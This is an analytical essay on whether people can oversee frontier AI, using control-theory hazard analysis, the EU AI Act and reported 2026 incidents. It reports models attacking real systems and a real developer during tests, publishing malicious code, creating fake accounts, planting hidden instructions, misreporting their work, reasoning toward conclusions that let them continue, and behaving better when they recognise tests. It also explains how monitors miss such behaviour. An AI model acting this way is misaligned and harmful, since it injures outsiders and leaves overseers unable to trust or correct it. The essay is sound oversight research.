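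Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, modelled an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and may be untrustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The analysis concentrates on the hazard that the agent sends confidential code out of the company. Mylius works through four unsafe control actions:

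- staff delay shutting the system down after an attempted leak
- a command to clear the agent's memory does not fully work
- a human auditor approves malicious work
- the agent keeps information between tasks that it should have lost

Carlucci and colleagues also modelled internal use, but focused mainly on people losing control of the company's code and infrastructure. Their STPA covers a software engineer, a safety team, a coding agent and the codebase. Its eight hazards include an agent with more permissions than its task needs, code that enters the codebase without an effective independent check, safeguards designed for a weaker model, and technical dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. For example, an engineer may leave excess permissions in place, or the safety team may stop an agent that is working normally.

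All of these analyses include a shutdown or withdrawal that comes too late, but the explanations differ. In Mylius's scenario, managers want to finish important research, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest a slow approval procedure or an alert stuck in a queue. Barrett and colleagues add that an organisation may depend on the AI too heavily to switch it off. Of these causes of delay, a faster alert would help only with the queue.

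None of these researchers analysed a real system using its developer's own data. Their work shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards for frontier AI, but not how often those hazards occur or whether another method would have missed them. Mylius found causes that the earlier safety case sketch had left out, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their method with others and leave open whether it would work for AI more capable than people. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios (the causal paths that lead to a hazard) and a second instance to group them into 35 types. They declined to rank these by importance without operational data. The studies are also not entirely independent, because Fillingham is an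 author of two of them, both of which thank Mylius for advice.

Mylius proposes a test that would provide some of the missing evidence. One or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with what the company's current methods had found, and record the cost. In a similar pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers analyse their internal use of AI in this way. They also want regulators to require developers to report figures regularly, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, with the sensitive details going only to a confidential auditor. Barrett and colleagues mainly call for more research, including on cases their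 single loop does not cover, such as systems with several AI agents or with AI that modifies its own training.

### The loss scenarios under the four conditions

Most of the scenarios fit one of the four conditions, though the studies do not sort them this way themselves.

| Condition violated | Barrett and colleagues | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety constraints are missing, vague or relaxed too early | Research deadlines take priority over security | A controller knows the safe action but would pay a price for taking it |
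| Action | The AI does not carry out a command | Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown | Automated systems have already spread the harmful output |
| Observability | The AI gives its overseers false information | Nobody checks that the agent's memory is clear | Routine data buries the important alert |
| Model | Overseers underestimate what the AI can do | Designers assume that an agent cannot persuade the auditor | Overseers trust the agent because it has worked well so far |
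| None of the four | The overseers' way of choosing actions is too slow | None in the worked examples | Each controller assumes that another is responsible |

Of the 35 types that Carlucci and colleagues list, nine concern missing or misleading feedback, which violates the observability condition. Another sixteen concern commands that don't get through or don't have the intended effect, and most of these violate the action condition. In the remaining ten, the controller has correct feedback and still does the wrong thing. On one reading, three of these ten are problems with the goal and four are problems with the model. The other three are a slow procedure, an overreaction to an earlier incident, and confusion over who is responsible. These are flaws in the control algorithm or in coordination, so they fit none of the four conditions.

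These counts do not measure risk, because STPA directs analysts to each part of the loop and they will find something to write under every heading. The sorting is more useful for choosing remedies. For example, Barrett and colleagues classify missing safety constraints under the control algorithm, which suggests that the overseers need a better procedure. But if a constraint is missing, someone must write it before a better procedure can help.

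Some scenarios are cases of asynchronous evolution, like the loss of Ariane 5. When a company upgrades its agent overnight, for example, the monitoring system may still be set up for the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower decline, in which staff grant more and more permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review a growing volume of code without extra reviewers. Each change is reasonable by itself, but all of them weaken control, so safeguards that should back each other up may come to miss the same problems.

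### Writing goals for a model and for its overseers

Developers increasingly write down how their models should behave. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that sets limits on the behaviour of its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models.

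*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal (2026), describes the main rules in Microsoft's draft code. Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule to complete it. These rules settle some conflicts between goals in advance, much as a minimum separation between aircraft does for air traffic controllers. For example, an agent that can finish a job only by using a password without permission should leave the job unfinished.

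"Human control" is harder to turn into a constraint that someone can check. Leveson's method would derive narrower constraints from it, as she did for the English reactor. For people to keep control of a coding agent, the agent must not be able to extend its own permissions, so the system that stores permissions must reject changes from the agent's account. An engineer can test whether it does. But no such test covers an agent that stays within its permissions and persuades an engineer to extend them. To rule that out, the developer has to decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

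Researchers can also write vague constraints. Carlucci and colleagues propose, among other constraints, that the delay in detecting and stopping an action must be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". This compares a length of time with a speed. They presumably mean that overseers must be able to stop a dangerous action before it does harm.

A model's overseers also need a goal, which the rules for the model do not give them. A model that accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists, but someone still has to decide when to shut it down. The overseers need their own constraint, such as a rule that they must stop any agent that tries to switch off its monitoring, even during urgent work. Without one, they would have to weigh safety against a deadline in the emergency, as in Mylius's scenario.

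Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why regulators may not supply such constraints. AI may develop faster than regulation, governments and companies may disagree about acceptable risk, and people may decide after a period without accidents that existing rules are unnecessary. They also cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without violating at least one of a few reasonable conditions. The theorem is a weak reason to expect missing constraints, because it applies just as much to speed limits, which governments set even though drivers disagree about them.

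A written rule also has to influence the model's behaviour. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used the draft in training. Even after training, a developer needs evidence that the model follows the rule in situations nobody has tested.

### Stopping, restricting, retraining and withholding

Stopping an instance is the fastest way for overseers to act on a model, but it does not undo what the instance has already done, and the same model may be running in many other places. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways a stop command can fail. For example, the agent may have started other processes that keep running, or the shutdown procedure may depend on the agent's cooperation.

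A stop command can also cause harm even when it works. If an agent is moving a database and has deleted the old copy before finishing the new one, stopping it there leaves the company without a complete database. The English reactor's program did similar harm by freezing the settings. Designers have to plan in advance how a shutdown will leave the process in a safe state.

An agent with restricted permissions can still do useful work. But the restriction may not take effect at once if the agent still holds a login it received under the old rules. Retraining can change the behaviour of every future instance, but it takes longer and is less predictable. In the chat-monitoring example, Barrett and colleagues point out that even a small update, such as adding a keyword to the agent's instructions, might change how it judges other conversations.

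Withholding a model before release gives overseers the most time. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

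OpenAI had a safety goal, tests that revealed a problem, and the power to act on the results, and it put safety ahead of a planned release. Withholding the model was also an efficient response in the sense of Ashby's law, because one decision prevented every way the model might misbehave with customers, and OpenAI did not need a separate remedy for each.

However, OpenAI could make this decision at its own pace, so the cancellation does not show that it could quickly stop a model that many customers depend on in an emergency. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, which is the situation that Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues analysed. OpenAI also chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so this use of the action condition depended on the company's own priorities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026),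 OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Overseers who are slower than the agent

An overseer has to detect a problem, decide what to do and make the decision take effect before harm occurs. If these steps take times *d*, *c* and *e*, and the harm comes after a time *h*, the overseer can prevent it only if

*d* + *c* + *e* < *h*

An AI agent can make *h* very short. Carlucci and colleagues put human review of a suspicious case at about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands in that time. If monitoring begins only after a session ends, and an agent does something dangerous in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a person may not see it for about eight and a half hours. By then, other staff may have approved the code and automated systems may have put it into use.

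Faster reviewers can only partly solve this problem. A developer can also let an automated monitor block dangerous actions immediately, which reduces all three delays. People then control the monitor instead of each action, and they need to know when it fails. Or the developer can increase *h* by slowing the agent down or holding back its output until someone has checked it. Carlucci and colleagues include both measures in their constraints. When output is held back, a slow review makes the code arrive late, but the code does no harm in the meantime. However, the delay gives the company a reason to relax the rule whenever it needs results quickly.

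Overseers who cannot react in time can try to act in advance. For example, they might remove an agent's access to a database before giving it a task that could lead it to delete something. Acting in advance makes the action condition depend on the model condition, because overseers have to know what the agent is likely to do. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may be poor at predicting this when the system is fast and complex.

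### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to writing the four conditions into law. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers' goal is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (the goal condition). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do (the model condition), to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong (the observability condition), and to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state (the action condition).

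The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers show this bias in the scenario where they stop checking an agent because it has worked well so far. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The security staff in Mylius's scenario lacked that authority.

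High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is very capable, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A coding agent that works only on its developer's own software would therefore usually fall outside Article 14, even if it could do more damage than a program that screens job applicants.

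The EU has postponed these duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

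## Whether overseers can observe the state of an advanced AI system

The developer of an AI model can record everything inside it, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The developer can also save every word the model reads and writes, which makes the record fuller than any a plant operator has had of a reactor. The model can be rerun from any point, and the state of its computation is completely observable in Kalman's sense.

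But overseers need to know the safety-relevant state, which is what the model is disposed to do and what it is currently trying to do. Nobody can yet read either reliably from billions of numbers. Rerunning the model shows what it does with one input, but not whether another would lead it to attack a stranger's computer, and there are far too many inputs to try them all. Overseers therefore have to infer the safety-relevant state from other feedback, mainly of five kinds.

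| Feedback | What overseers record | What they infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Actions in a staged situation | What the model would do in a real one | The model may recognise the test |
| Written reasoning | Text the model writes before acting | What it is trying to do | The text may leave out or distort the reasons |
| Readings of activations | Numbers inside the model | What it represents but does not write | The tools can misread the numbers |
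| Logs of actions | Commands, messages and file changes | Whether it is breaking a constraint | There are too many for people to read |
| The model's own reports | Answers to questions, accounts of its work | What it knows and has done | Answers change with the wording and can be false |

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, researchers stage a situation in which a model could misbehave and count how often it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, considers this much harder than testing abilities. A model needs to break into a computer only once to show that it can, but it could behave well in every test and still misbehave in a situation that nobody staged.

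In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. A refusal does no damage, but it doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the research if it had taken part.

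Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one session in 10,000, a test of 500 sessions has about a 95% chance of missing it. In a million sessions with customers, it would happen about a hundred times.

Tests also depend on which situations their designers thought of. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low. In September 2026, after finding that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This is the same kind of omission the control room designers made when they left out a display for a situation they had not foreseen.

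### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act. A person or another AI can read it and may spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out. This works only if the text contains the considerations that determine what the model does.

The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents is a good test of that assumption. Mythos 5 was supposed to hack a fictional company, and its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, for its target to install. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

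In July, Anthropic concluded that the model had believed what it wrote. By September, Anthropic had run further experiments and withdrawn this conclusion. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

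The researchers then went back to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

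Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a session. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real, but they caught the other incidents tested. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Readings of activations

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations that its text leaves out. Anthropic used two tools to do this for the PyPI incident. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of plain English that is supposed to describe what the activation represents. The other, a template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

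Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page while the autoencoder described a real one. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

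These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the autoencoder's descriptions can include false details. Even an accurate description may show only that the model represented the possibility that the page was real, not that it believed the page was real. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is also small. Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive by itself and trusts the written reasoning and answers to questions more, largely because researchers have more experience in interpreting them.

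### Logs of actions

A log of actions requires the least inference about what happened. If an agent uploads a package, the log records the upload regardless of what the agent believed. But whether the upload breaks a constraint can depend on facts outside the log. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Its commands might have looked much the same in a permitted attack, so a monitor would have had to know who owned the server to tell the two apart.

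The volume of logs is a larger problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed in which models also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as severe.

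Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people more than 400 working years. Overseers therefore have to rely on AI to read AI logs, and they need to know how often the reviewing model misses something. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but this can't show how many unknown ones the scan missed.

### The model's own reports

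The easiest way to find out what a model is doing is to ask it. Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it had seen more evidence but almost never acknowledged this.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question said that its operators would not see the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model knows, but an overseer can ask several questions and at least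 learn from inconsistent answers not to trust the model.

Models also report on work they have finished. If a model's write-up of an experiment overstates the result, a manager who has only the write-up will think the research is going better than it is. Someone who measures the result independently can notice the overstatement.

Such reports can even make correct feedback look wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) describes tests in which automated graders flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. Based on the model's account of its work, peralice at first thought the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered to what the solutions did.

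### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

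Software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 attempts. In the worst case, it tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by planting malicious code in software the target may use. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, refused the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute found no resulting harm.

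The activity began on 25 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the first warning came on 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team could see from network traffic that something was wrong without knowing what the model was trying to do.

The traffic could not show whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking a real person. Its reasoning referred to its targets as "personas", and in August the institute was still unsure what the model had understood. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with changed information. In a long task, a model's earlier work is periodically replaced with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed wording that falsely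 implied a simulation, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real.

In some runs, the researchers let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model made up the responses to its commands. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Once they had added about four statements to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements in the summary, it still attacked the maintainer or prepared to in all 25 runs. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. An overseer who asked Mythos 5 about the attack could have received a correct answer and wrongly concluded that it would not go ahead.

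Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, though. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed clear evidence of a gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Alternatively, a question may make a model consider something it would otherwise ignore. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model had not considered such harm while it was working, though its answer may have been sincere.

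The researchers also think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusions that let it continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers use such files. All the bad reasons supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is limited evidence of bias, because the maintainer was real and one would expect arguments for the truth to be sound more often. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

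Anthropic studied the same incident and published its findings on the same day in October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, running each challenge several times, to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

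| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
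| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. A behavioural test alone would not have shown this difference. A score of zero in 300 runs also does not mean that a model never attacks. If Opus 5.5 attacked in 1% of such situations, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attack in 300 independent runs. These runs repeated the same 100 challenges three times, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent runs.

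The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer models may be safer, or they may only be better at detecting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

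According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic has some evidence for better training, because it found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But this doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from training, and both explanations could be partly true.

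One way to separate them is to tell a model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice tried this on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the change of wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments.

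Suppose nevertheless that a model takes the shortcut 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it does not. If it recognises a fraction *q* of tests, its measured rate will be

7*q* + 34(1 − *q*) per cent

A model that recognises no tests will score 34%, one that recognises half of them 20.5%, and one that recognises them all 7%. All three would take the shortcut equally often in real use if they never mistook real work for a test. A falling score can therefore mean that the test has become easier to recognise.

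Anthropic looks for a model's awareness of being tested in its activations as well as in its text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore gives readers a reason not to trust the audit fully, but doesn't help them correct its results.

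Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In the institute's challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had thought real people would suffer. But models can also mistake real situations for simulations, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

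### The case that overseers can observe enough

According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected any consistent misalignment in the model.

The best argument for this optimism is that overseers can experiment on a model in ways that nobody can on a person. After the collision over Überlingen, investigators could not send the air traffic controller back to the same minute with different information. The researchers who studied Mythos 5 sent the model back to the same point 225 times with different information, and learned that its answers and actions responded differently to the same facts. They also had its written reasoning, which they describe as crucial to understanding the incident.

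Overseers can also combine several kinds of feedback that have different weaknesses. The monitors that read reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, but the live monitors would have caught it, and so would the cyber safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the exercise. Activations can reveal a doubt that the model's text omits, and a log records an upload even if the model's output contradicts it. Better interpretability tools would also help, and they would not need to explain every number in the model, because overseers need only the safety-relevant state.

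Overseers can enforce some constraints without knowing the model's intentions. If an agent must never create accounts on outside websites, they can check a log to see whether it has. Compliance is easier to observe when a constraint covers actions rather than motives, though it is harder to write a constraint on actions that covers every harmful one.

The weakness of this argument is that feedback can arrive too late. The institute's experiments did not explain until October what had happened in July. They help a developer decide how to train the next model, but an overseer who has to stop an attack can't wait three months. The argument also depends on the different kinds of feedback failing independently. In the PyPI incident, the same belief about a simulation distorted the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, and it misled the monitors that relied on the reasoning.

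### The case that measurement changes the process

The opposite view is that better instruments may not be enough, because an AI model can react to being measured. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, much as a company tidies up before an inspection. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have argued this in the most detail, although they do not claim that observing a model is impossible.

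Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. If so, a model's reasoning could come to contain sincere-looking justifications for harmful actions, even if the model did not want to deceive anyone, and a monitor would find less and less to flag. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they lack details of how the developers trained the models. Anthropic looked for the cause in its own training and found no single one, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during the training runs it examined.

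In the extreme case, a safe model and an unsafe one would give the same feedback in every test, so nobody could tell them apart before release. Current models are not like this. Mythos 5 gave different answers in private, judged the same evidence differently out of context, and attacked often enough for researchers to study the behaviour. But developers have mainly learned to detect such differences in models that rarely recognise tests, and newer models recognise tests more often.

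The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes from this that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main basis for control, so developers should release models in stages, monitor them live and regularly reconsider whether to keep them in use. Live monitoring avoids much of the problem of artificial tests because overseers observe the model during real work. But they can observe a dangerous action only once the model has begun it, so overseers who rely on live monitoring must be able to block the action before it does harm.

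## Whether overseers can have an adequate model of an advanced AI system

Overseers need a process model of the AI system to interpret feedback, for example to tell whether a test result or a line in a log indicates danger. Engineers also call the AI system itself a model, but a process model is the overseer's picture of that system. By Leveson's standard, this picture can be incomplete as long as an overseer who relies on it breaks no safety constraint.

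### What an adequate model has to distinguish

One can think of a process model as a way of sorting the system's possible behaviours into classes, with the overseer responding the same way to every behaviour in a class. The model is adequate for a constraint if, for every class, the overseer has a response that satisfies the constraint whichever behaviour in that class occurs. By this standard, overseers don't have to know what the system will do next.

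Suppose a coding agent must never delete a customer database. The overseer's model only needs to distinguish commands that can reach the database from commands that cannot. The overseer can then block the first kind and allow the second, even if the agent is a far better programmer and the overseer cannot predict its next command.

Now suppose the agent must never put a hidden weakness into the company's software, and the overseer can tell only whether code passes its tests. Both sound and sabotaged code can pass. If the overseer allows all code that passes, sabotaged code will sooner or later get through and break the constraint. Blocking all of it would prevent this, but the agent would then achieve nothing.

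Even a crude model of an AI system can be adequate if overseers block every behaviour they cannot distinguish from a dangerous one, and can do so in time. When the system is more capable than its overseers, it is hard to do this and still get useful work from it.

### More behaviours than an overseer can distinguish

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, an overseer needs to tell an AI system's behaviours apart only if they need different responses. One argument from this law is that overseers cannot have an adequate model because a capable system can behave in far more ways than a person can tell apart. The argument doesn't apply to the database example, where the million commands need only two responses.

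The argument is more convincing when the dangerous behaviours share no feature that the overseer can recognise. An agent that must not leak a password could attach it to an email or spell it out in the first letters of the email's sentences. An overseer can add a class for every trick they know, but a more capable system may find others. Blocking all outgoing messages would stop every email trick, including those the overseer doesn't know, but the agent could then no longer send email.

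### No program can check every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues from the theory of computation that nobody can contain an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

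No checker can always tell whether running a program would harm people, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program *T* and input *I*, one could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when *T* stops, so checking it would show whether *T* stops.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To tell whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists.

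Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure can decide whether to let it act.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. People can still settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues compare their problem to finding busy beavers, small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify these programs, and in 2016 about 40 five-state candidates remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases and proved that a program found in 1989 holds the record.

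The proof also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which the overseer must stop every harmful program and allow all others. An overseer who cares mainly about safety can accept a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs. Such a checker could reject the Goldbach program because it contains a harmful instruction, without working out whether the program would ever reach it.

The result also has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody has a general method for telling which of those programs are harmful. Companies still limit the damage by restricting what programs on the laptop may do.

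Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. This is a serious point about how useful a restricted system would be, but it is not part of the proof. They also overlook that overseers can verify a barrier around the system instead of the system itself. An engineer can check that opening a door cuts the power to an outlet without predicting who will open it.

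### Predicting a better player

Another common argument uses chess. A novice who could predict every move a grandmaster would make could play those moves and be just as strong. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, and by the same reasoning an overseer cannot predict everything a more capable AI system will do.

But the novice can still predict that the grandmaster will probably win, and that a bishop starting on a white square will never stand on a black one. A safety constraint needs a prediction like the one about the bishop, which holds however good the player is, because it follows from the rules.

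An AI agent on a company's network has no such complete set of rules. Its overseers can list what they think it can do, but an unknown software flaw or a badly configured server can allow actions they didn't list, as when Claude Mythos 5 had internet access in an exercise meant to run without it. Overseers can rely on a barrier without predicting what the agent will do, but they need an accurate model of the barrier.

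### Restricting the system until a simple model fits

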